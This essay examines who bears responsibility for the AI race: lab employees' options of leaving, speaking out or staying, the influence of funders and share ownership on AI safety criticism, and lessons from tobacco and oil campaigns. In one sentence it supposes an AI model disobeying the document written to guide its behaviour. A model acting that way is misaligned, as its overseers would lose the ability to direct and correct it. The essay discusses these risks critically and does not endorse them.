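Three of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, and that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Marks was staying because he hoped his safety research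 would make extinction less likely.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, but not an unusual one. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Even if the figure is wrong, believing it affects how much blame a person deserves. An engineer who thinks the danger is negligible may be careless, but he isn't knowingly taking a one in ten chance with everybody's life.

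This makes the most candid employees the easiest to blame. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport was furious that staff could describe such a danger and then, as he put it, declare that they had no interest in stopping. That is unfair to Marks, who had said that many of them wanted to slow down. If critics attack only the employees who admit to being worried, the others will learn to keep quiet.

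### Leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organization goes wrong. They can leave it (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). A worried lab employee can leave quietly, leave and speak out, stay and press for change, or stay and do safety work.

Someone who leaves a lab quietly gives up a salary and perhaps some shares. The lab loses her work but can hire someone else, and the public learns nothing. One machine learning specialist gave up capabilities work (making models more powerful) and said in an online discussion about ten years later that he still couldn't estimate how much difference this had made. He said he'd had some good ideas early and might have carried them out badly, but he might also have sped OpenAI up by 2% by asking good questions at lunch.

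The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he left. He kept his reasons from his colleagues, and the Manhattan Project tested a bomb about seven months later. He had more influence once he spoke out. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization. Rotblat left when his reason for building the bomb no longer applied. AI researchers who say they work at a lab only because of its competitors could decide in advance what would make them leave, though those competitors show no sign of giving up.

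Coxon also meant only to leave at first, but then concluded that his resignation could be useful, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. His announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell to Anthropic in February 2026, which Frank Landymore of Futurism found "painfully devoid of specifics", drew about a million in two days.

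Politicians also responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace four days after Coxon's posts, but the timing doesn't prove that he caused their call, since Altman had already suggested in July that the industry might have to slow down. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was lucky, because the public had turned against data centers that spring. He adds that a claim, true or not, can spread mainly because other people are repeating it. The next researcher to resign may get far less attention.

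Emily Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. He had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, and WVIA quoted him as optimistic about agreements between American labs, but these ideas were meant more for companies and governments than for worried readers. By November he was speaking to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. He said that Anthropic should refuse to build self-improving AI and that only political action would slow the labs down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

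Hirschman noticed that exit has a drawback, because the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, and it then loses its best critics. They may also strengthen a competitor. Leike's move from OpenAI to its main rival, Anthropic, had both effects.

### Staying and pressing for change

In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. They wanted companies to promise not to enforce silence about risks. In a passage quoted by The Hill, they wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough because those focus on illegal activity, and the law didn't yet cover many of the risks that worried them. Some of them also feared retaliation.

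Two years later, a far larger group of employees at the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI research.

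The letter soon had 1,324 signatories, according to Simon Willison's blog. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved an early copy of the list, with 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Hubinger and Coxon all signed. Coxon had therefore tried voice six weeks before he chose exit.

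The letter asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording made so much support possible, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

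Because of this wording, the signatories also asked nothing of their own employers. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Neither had to change anything to do so. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another lab, hoped the letter would create "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. That could make restraint less risky if the race is an assurance game. But employees risk little by signing a letter that the chief executive has signed too, yet 267 people on the early list withheld their names.

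Hirschman thought that voice works better when the organization believes the speaker might leave. OpenAI's staff used that threat in 2023 to get Altman back, but the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made no such threat. If several hundred of the signatories at Anthropic had refused to work on automating AI research until the company met some condition, its leaders would have had to answer them, but the employees would also have taken a much bigger risk.

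### Joining a lab to make it safer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In the essay explaining his decision, he put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing the catastrophe, that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

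He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He believes the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he'd like to be. He also argues that this doesn't settle whether he should work there, because someone can do good inside an organization that does harm overall. In his view, the world needs both restraint and better safety methods, and some of the ways a lab can help, such as sharing evidence of danger, also make restraint easier.

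Carlsmith took seriously several objections to joining Anthropic. One was that his work could miss the main problem, since a model might disobey the document he was helping to write. Another was that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, a problem he admitted he was making worse. To protect his freedom to speak, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He said he would leave if he could no longer write as he wanted, or if he came to think that joining had been a mistake.

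Carlsmith's position is consistent, but it depends on him recognizing when to leave. Hirschman warned that members of an organization doing serious public harm can find it harder to leave as things get worse, because they become more convinced that they must stay to prevent worse. A safety researcher who stays at a lab because the danger is growing could give the same reason every year. Carlsmith wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

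80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, was similarly divided in a 2023 review of jobs at leading AI labs. It thought such a job might be the best option for some readers, but that some roles could be very harmful. It therefore advised people to assess each role individually and consider carefully whether it would do harm.

### The case that capabilities staff should stop

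One critic in an online discussion argued that anyone at Anthropic working on capabilities should stop, because the company wasn't doing the good that was supposed to justify racing. Anthropic says that being at the frontier helps it get good regulation passed, and the critic pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a counterexample. One of Anthropic's co-founders had criticized the bill for vague definitions, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines that he said could threaten smaller companies. The bill's author replied that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on a training run. A company can support regulation without supporting every bill, but an employee can reasonably check whether Anthropic is doing the good it uses to justify racing.

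Newport suggested a narrower halt, in which the labs would give up AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits. He believed this would hardly affect their projected revenue, but he gave no figures. Still, an engineer could refuse to build such agents without resigning, and so make a smaller personal sacrifice.

Researchers can reply that their lab would replace them if they left. How much that excuses them depends partly on who the replacement would be, because a researcher can be easy for her employer to replace and still hard for the industry to replace. To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher who does 10 units of useful work a year leaves the industry, and her lab replaces her with a rival's researcher who does 9. The rival then hires someone who does 8 from a third lab, which hires a newcomer who does 5. Her own lab loses only 1 unit a year,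 but the three labs together lose 5, as their combined work falls from 27 units to 22.

Very high pay is some evidence that the best researchers are scarce. One participant in the discussion pointed out that breakthroughs often come from a few people whose approach was unpopular until it worked, and doubted that someone else would have come up with GPT a month later if its main inventor had worked on a different problem. Most engineers are easier to replace. But they can still matter as a group, even if each of them makes little difference alone, and Coxon urged lab researchers not to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

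### Safety work, seniority and pay

Safety staff have a better defense than capabilities staff if their work reduces the danger. A pretraining researcher makes the model more powerful, so her defense depends on the company's whole case for racing being right. Carlsmith argues that a safety researcher may do good even if that case is wrong. But working on safety doesn't guarantee this defense, since reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. A researcher who publishes a method that every lab can use has a stronger defense than one whose work mainly lets her company release a product sooner.

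Senior people bear more responsibility because they know more and can change more. Pachocki signed the July letter and later said he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. But Nolan reported that OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. A chief scientist can argue against a training run before it starts, while a new engineer may hear about it only when someone assigns her part of the work.

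Lab employees who have already earned a fortune can't easily say that they need the job, and those who are about to earn one have an incentive to believe that the job is harmless. Boursorama's *“Dingue” de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of Coxon's former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic went public in November. This gives some support to Geoffrey Miller's charge that the labs pay people to ignore their doubts, though Hubinger and Marks voiced theirs two months before the shares began trading. Carlsmith tried to limit the problem by keeping his spending low enough that he could afford to leave or see his shares lose value.

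Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. At Stanford that month, he called them "blood money" but hesitated to part with them, explaining, "I like money, bro." After people mocked him online, he pledged to give everything the shares earned to AI safety organizations. Giving the money away removes his stake in OpenAI's success, but OpenAI keeps whatever he contributed to its models.

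## Whether funding ties mute criticism of the labs

Jacob Coxon attacked OpenAI in public while he still owned its shares. Some campaigners suspect that other people with ties to the labs are less outspoken. Their charge is that parts of the AI safety community prefer to blame Moloch for the race because blaming people would mean naming their own donors, employers and friends. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused one of the field's biggest funders of refusing to support her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

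Even if funding ties do mute criticism of the labs, the structural explanation might still be right. A doctor who takes a drug company's money may be correct that its drug works, but a patient would still want a second opinion from a doctor who takes none. The ties matter because outsiders depend on people near the labs to learn how much freedom the executives have.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

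In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected the partnership, which would give it a role in OpenAI's approach to safety, to bring more benefit than the work the money funded.

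The same announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but no longer knew of any clear disagreements.

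Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made an early version of the charge a month later. He reasoned that if the money didn't mean much to OpenAI, the lab must have been getting something else, and he thought it was public support from a funder known for its concern about AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Those other grants soon exceeded it in total. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the funder's total for AI safety at more than $580 million, of which the OpenAI grant is about 5%.

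Open Philanthropy's own account gives some support to Hoffman's worry. A funder that wants influence inside a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if the funder owns no shares.

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety strategy. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei. He later led a rewrite of the company's scaling policy that removed its pledge to pause. Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, was on Anthropic's board for a time.

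### Tallinn's investment and his reply to critics

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz invested too. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold most of them for $884 million.

When Remmelt Ellen accused Anthropic's founders of speeding up the race, Tallinn answered him online. He said critics who ask why he invests in a technology that worries him usually assume, wrongly, that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capitalists would probably have backed Anthropic if he hadn't. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. Higher returns let him give more,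 and he thinks his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly.

Tallinn accepted that the criticism was fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose roughly as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If ten worried investors each conclude that their own money makes no difference, all ten may invest in the same lab. He also said that he had hesitated because investing might signal approval, and that having investors known for their concern about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

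His reply is plausible as far as the amount of money goes, since Anthropic later raised far more from Amazon and other companies. But Tallinn also believed that the founders hadn't wanted venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part at the start. If so, his money was worth more to them than the same sum from a venture capitalist.

The reply also doesn't address the charge about muted criticism. It is about whether Tallinn's investment sped up Anthropic, but an investor might dislike seeing the company attacked even if his money made no difference to it. Another participant in the discussion had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it.

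### Shares that may become grants

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name reflected its growing work for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Those other donors had given more than $100 million through it in 2024, and over twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization had given away $7 billion in total and was on course to give $2 billion in 2026, and called it a favorite of Anthropic's executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he had no idea how much Anthropic's staff would give.

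Anthropic's seven founders have all promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its prospectus, and the shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83, which made each stake worth about $20 billion. Eighty percent of these shares alone would be worth about $112 billion, or 16 times what Coefficient has given to date.

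Nobody can force them to keep that promise, and most of the money won't arrive at once. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell, but other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

Some of this money could reach the organizations that check Anthropic's work. The company's scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has pointed out that many employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review it.

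Transformer found that AI nonprofits have different rules about donations from AI companies and their employees. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety has no published policy on donations from lab employees. Even under a strict policy, lab employees' money may still reach a nonprofit, because an engineer can give to a large fund that makes grants to many groups.

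The technology site TNW argued that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth. If Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' pledges would lose half their value, so a watchdog that relied on them would have a reason to hope the company did well. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a similar problem because it owns about 26% of the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that some leaders of other nonprofits question the foundation's independence.

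Berger responded that there would be much less scrutiny without philanthropy. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to analyze the attack on Hugging Face, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, but Berger said the institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

### Pressure, self-censorship and selection

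Suppose a nonprofit whose main donor owns shares in Anthropic publishes a report on the AI race that blames incentives and names no executive. The report would read the same in each of three cases. The donor may have phoned the director and threatened to end the grant if she criticized Amodei. She may have cut a paragraph about Amodei because the grant was up for renewal in March, even though the donor never raised the subject. Or she may have always blamed incentives, and the donor may have picked her partly because he agrees with her.

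Pressure from a donor is the easiest of these to prove, because it can leave emails, conditions in a contract, or a grant that ends soon after the recipient criticizes a lab. No such document has come out about Anthropic's investors. The nearest thing is a claim by Oliver Habryka. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, he said that Moskovitz's worries about his reputation had limited Open Philanthropy's grants since mid-2023, and Open Philanthropy disputed this. If Habryka is right, a donor's worries affected who got money, but Moskovitz may have been avoiding controversy in general rather than protecting Anthropic.

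Self-censorship would appear as a gap between what people say in public and what they say anonymously, or after they stop needing the money. The existing evidence is thin. One newcomer to the field had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to argue publicly for safety policies because of fears about the effect on Anthropic. That is hearsay, but people inside the labs also expect to be tempted to self-censor. Joe Carlsmith wrote that concentrating so many safety researchers at Anthropic could make people less willing to speak out against it. He added that informal social pressure can restrict what employees say even when their agreements with the company don't. He also wrote that owning shares could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially.

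Another Anthropic employee keeps a written list of events that would justify quitting, and has resolved not to count pay or promised donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. This precaution shows that the employee takes the danger of being swayed by money seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone has been swayed. Critics can also stay silent for more ordinary reasons. In 2024, one critic wrote a document for Anthropic employees about the company's lobbying, and a year later still vaguely intended to turn it into something public.

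A funder's choice of applicants can change which views are common in a field without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, and half blame executives for the race while half blame structural incentives. If a funder supports 10 from the first group and 40 from the second, four-fifths of the researchers it funds will blame incentives, and all of them will be sincere. An outsider could detect this by comparing successful applicants with equally good ones the funder rejected, but funders seldom publish their rejections.

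Elmore's complaint is about one such rejection. Coefficient might simply doubt that protests work. Under its old name, it paid for campaigns that pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, so it doesn't object to confronting companies in general. This makes her suspicion a little more plausible. But Carlsmith, who once studied those campaigns for Coefficient, found their results remarkable, and protests against AI labs have no comparable record. Coefficient has conceded that AI safety funding is concentrated in its hands, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

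### Critics who have ties

Funding ties have not stopped several people from attacking the labs. Tallinn was an investor in Anthropic when he signed a March 2023 open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, which he helped found, published the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book condemning the labs after their institute, MIRI, accepted $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, but the book came out five years later, when the grant could no longer have been at risk. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation even though its main funder is Coefficient.

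Carlsmith showed his essay about joining Anthropic to communications staff there and at Open Philanthropy before he published it. The published version still contained his warnings about the company.

These examples are good evidence against the claim that ties keep people from criticizing the labs, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that ties keep people from naming culprits. Carlsmith attributed the danger to "race dynamics and other incentives" and mentioned the good intentions of Anthropic's leaders. The 2023 letter addressed labs in general and accused no executive by name. Yudkowsky and Soares did discuss what particular leaders had said and why they might have said it.

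Structural explanations can also be critical of the labs, however. One critic argued in 2024 that investors and cloud companies force any frontier lab to maximize profit, and that treating Altman as unusually deceptive misses the point. He concluded that safety advocates should stop thinking of labs as allies and treat their policy teams as ordinary corporate lobbyists, which someone trying to protect a lab would be unlikely to argue.

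Money could also direct criticism towards a funder's rival. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports Alex Bores among other candidates, and Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores and three other politicians. Bores has accused OpenAI of fighting mandatory audits. There is no sign that the donations changed what he says, and he wrote New York's RAISE Act, which one of Anthropic's founders criticized. Anyone with ties to one lab should still be able to judge both by the same standard. Someone who blames competition when Anthropic weakens a safety policy, but blames Altman's character when OpenAI does, is probably being loyal to Anthropic.

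### What people close to the labs know

People with ties to the labs might also prefer structural explanations for the innocent reason that they know more about the constraints. An employee whose company lost a customer after delaying a model has seen competitive pressure at work. An outsider sees only the chief executive announcing the next release, and may give him too much credit or blame.

People may also have held their beliefs before they had ties to a lab. Someone who thinks the race will continue no matter who runs the labs has a good reason to join or invest in the most careful one, while someone who thinks that lab's founders are villains will stay away. People with ties would then favor structural explanations even if money had never changed anyone's opinion.

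People who know the labs well but don't depend on them can help separate the effects of knowledge from those of loyalty. Karen Hao reported on OpenAI for years and concluded that its leaders' choices mattered a great deal. Coxon, who left Anthropic with no shares in it, put some of the blame on his colleagues as well as on competition. Two people can't settle the question, but neither concluded that the leaders had no choice.

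An insider who says that competition makes a delay impossible could also say which investor objected to the last delay, or how many customers left. Confidentiality agreements may prevent her from giving these details, but until someone does, outsiders cannot tell whether she is reporting a constraint or repeating what her boss told her.

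## What campaigns against tobacco and oil executives achieved

Outsiders learned how much tobacco executives knew mainly because an insider broke a confidentiality agreement. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. Newspapers began publishing them in May 1994, about three weeks after the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified before Congress.

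### Seven executives under oath

On 14 April 1994 Henry Waxman, the Democratic chairman of the House subcommittee on health, swore in the seven tobacco executives. He said that "corporations and their senior executives" must answer to Congress and the public, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. All seven testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. William Campbell of Philip Morris said that "cigarette smoking is not addictive", compared nicotine to the caffeine in coffee, and said he smoked himself. When the executives likened smoking to eating dessert, Waxman answered that "Twinkies don't kill a single American", according to the Roanoke Times' *Cigarettes*.

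The leaked documents made this testimony look dishonest. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written that the company was in the business of "selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Congressman Martin Meehan asked the Justice Department to investigate the seven for perjury, in a letter reproduced by PBS (1994).

To prove perjury, prosecutors must show that a witness knew his statement was false. The seven executives had testified about what they believed, and a memo written by one company's lawyer 31 years earlier doesn't prove what another company's chief executive believed in 1994. Attorney General Janet Reno closed the criminal investigation without charges after nearly five years, as News On 6's *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* reported. Prosecutors had already obtained one guilty plea, to a misdemeanor, from a small biotechnology company that had helped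 Brown & Williamson develop high-nicotine tobacco.

None of the seven still held his post by January 1998, when Congress summoned the heads of five tobacco companies to testify again, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998). It isn't clear that any of them lost his job because of the earlier hearing. One had run American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson's parent company bought in the year of that hearing. Their successors conceded that nicotine was addictive in the ordinary sense, but by then they wanted Congress to approve a legal settlement. They also kept selling cigarettes, as someone who explains the industry by its incentives would expect.

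Waxman lost his chairmanship when Republicans won the House in November 1994, and Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009.

### Who paid

The largest financial penalty came from lawsuits by states to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the biggest cigarette companies promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters and to close their trade bodies. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds passed much of the cost on to smokers by raising prices 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement.

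On the day Reno closed the criminal investigation, she filed a civil suit under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organized crime. The Department of Justice's *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999) lists nine companies and two trade bodies as defendants, but no individuals.

In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for fifty years, as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. But she couldn't take the profits they had made from this, because an appeals court had already held that civil remedies under the racketeering law must prevent future wrongs, as FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* explained. She also refused the government's request for $14 billion in other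 remedies. Instead she banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* put their costs in the tens of millions of dollars and quoted an analyst who considered the ruling a complete win "from a business perspective". After years of appeals, the corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

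The companies paid, but they passed much of the cost on to their customers, and no chief executive went to prison or was fined over the testimony.

The government did consider targeting the managers. One of its expert witnesses was Max Bazerman, a Harvard professor who studies misconduct in organizations. In *Written Direct Examination of Max H. Bazerman, Ph.D*, he argued that even "the most honest of managers and executives" would make biased decisions as long as the companies rewarded sales and profit. He described an experiment in which people read the same file about a road accident, took the role of plaintiff or defendant, and guessed what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' guesses were about twice as high as the defendants', although nobody gained by guessing wrong.

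This is a structural explanation, but Bazerman asked the court to consider removing senior management as well as changing how the companies paid and promoted people. He evidently thought new managers would help only if their incentives changed too. He later said he had been pressed to soften his advice about removing managers and had refused, according to California Healthline's *Kessler Recommends Settlement in DOJ Lawsuit Against Tobacco Companies*. Judge Kessler didn't order anyone's removal.

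The case also shows that an executive could act against the rest of the industry. In 1997 the head of Liggett, the smallest major cigarette company, settled with a group of states, admitted that nicotine was addictive and handed over documents. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Senator Wyden and AMA Join Tobacco-Free Kids* used his admission to demand new hearings. Liggett was also the only cigarette maker that Judge Kessler cleared. Its small size partly explains why it settled, because it had little to lose from a settlement that hurt the other companies and could easily have gone bankrupt fighting the states.

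Until then, the companies had kept an agreement for decades. The government accused them of having conspired since the 1950s and of withholding cigarettes that might have been less harmful. They competed fiercely for smokers, yet none broke the agreement by advertising how dangerous its rivals' products were. Competitors can evidently restrain themselves together. But the tobacco companies' restraint protected their profits, whereas a slower AI race would probably reduce the labs' profits.

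### An advertising campaign against the companies

The settlement also paid for a foundation that launched a national advertising campaign called "truth" in 2000. Its advertisements told teenagers how tobacco companies had manipulated people like them. In one, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking.

Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the campaign in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2005. They used a survey of about 50,000 school students each spring from 1997 to 2002 to test whether smoking had fallen further in areas where the advertisements had run more often. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0%, and Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22% of that drop, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign.

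The foundation hadn't assigned the advertisements to areas at random, so heavily exposed areas may have differed from others in ways the researchers missed. Some of the researchers also worked for the foundation. Still, the result is evidence that attacks on an industry can do more than vent anger.

The Truth campaign is weaker evidence for attacking individuals, because the settlement forbade the foundation to use this money for a "personal attack" on anyone or to vilify a company. The cigarette maker Lorillard sued over the advertisements, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that they didn't break the rule. The campaign's website does cite the seven executives' testimony, but Farrelly and colleagues didn't test whether mentioning executives made an advertisement more effective.

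### Prices and smoking bans

Researchers have much more evidence about taxes. In a 2011 review, the International Agency for Research on Cancer found that when cigarette prices rise by 10% in a rich country, people buy about 4% fewer cigarettes. The 45-cent increase after the settlement raised prices by about a fifth, so on that estimate it would have cut sales by about 8%. But the effect varies between groups. Levy and Meara studied American birth records from before and after the increase and found that smoking among pregnant women fell much less than earlier research had predicted.

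Workplace smoking bans also reduced smoking. In 2002, Fichtenberg and Glantz combined 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that 3.8% fewer employees smoked where there was a ban, and that those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day.

No comparable study shows that the 1994 hearing by itself reduced smoking, but the hearing and the leaked documents turned the public against the companies just as the states began to sue. The lawsuits produced both the price increase and the money for "truth". Public shaming may have helped make a settlement possible, but the companies could have outlasted the shaming if nobody had sued them.

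### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Critics of the oil industry also have internal documents to cite. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), writing in *Science*, collected every global warming projection they could find in documents and papers by scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, from 1977 to 2003. They compared the projections with the temperatures that followed and found that between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the test. The projections averaged about 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what happened.

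Meanwhile Exxon's leaders were telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, chief executive Lee Raymond said the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. He retired at the end of 2005 with a package that press reports valued at about $400 million.

Supran and colleagues show that Exxon's scientists knew fossil fuels would warm the planet, which is strong evidence against the company. The evidence against Raymond is less complete, because a critic would still have to show which of the scientists' forecasts he read and understood. Exxon denies that it misled anyone.

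In a 2014 paper, the geographer Richard Heede calculated the emissions from the coal, oil, gas and cement that 90 companies and state enterprises had produced since 1854. These emissions made up 63% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted since 1751. Chevron accounted for about 3.5% and ExxonMobil for 3.2%.

Most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel, so Heede's figures don't measure how much less warming there would have been without Exxon. If Exxon had pumped less oil, Saudi Arabia might have pumped more. This replacement argument works better for oil, which many producers sell in nearly identical form, than for a frontier model that only a few labs can build.

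### The 2021 hearing and a boardroom revolt

On 28 October 2021, a House committee tried to repeat Waxman's hearing with the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP's American business and Shell's. Testifying under oath by video, they accepted the science, unlike the tobacco executives, and said that climate change was real and that burning fossil fuels contributed to it. They denied that their companies had misled the public. The chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, asked them to promise not to fund efforts against climate action, and when none did, she announced subpoenas for their documents. Her party lost the House a year later. In 2024 two senior Democrats asked the Justice Department to investigate the industry, but under President Trump the department has instead sued to stop some of the climate cases.

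The investment fund Engine No. 1 had more success against individuals. In May 2021, with only about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, it persuaded other shareholders to replace three of the company's twelve directors. The fund had criticized both Exxon's returns and its plans for a low-carbon economy. Two years later, Exxon agreed to buy a large shale oil producer for almost $60 billion. Three new directors are a minority, so this isn't a full test of what different leaders would do, but the company still wanted to produce more oil.

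### The climate lawsuits

Most of the pressure on oil companies now comes from lawsuits by states and cities. Mother Jones' *Big Oil Is Getting Sued for Heat Deaths* (2026) counted nearly 40 pending cases in July 2026. At least five had reached discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents. In a newer case, a woman is suing several oil companies for the wrongful death of her mother, who died of overheating in Washington in 2021, on the hottest day in the state's history. A judge refused to dismiss that case in July 2026.

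In other states the companies have won. Maryland's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of three suits in March 2026 because it thought they amounted to regulating pollution in other states and countries, according to Mondaq's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of State Climate Change Suits*. Mother Jones reported that five states have recently passed laws shielding fossil fuel companies from such claims.

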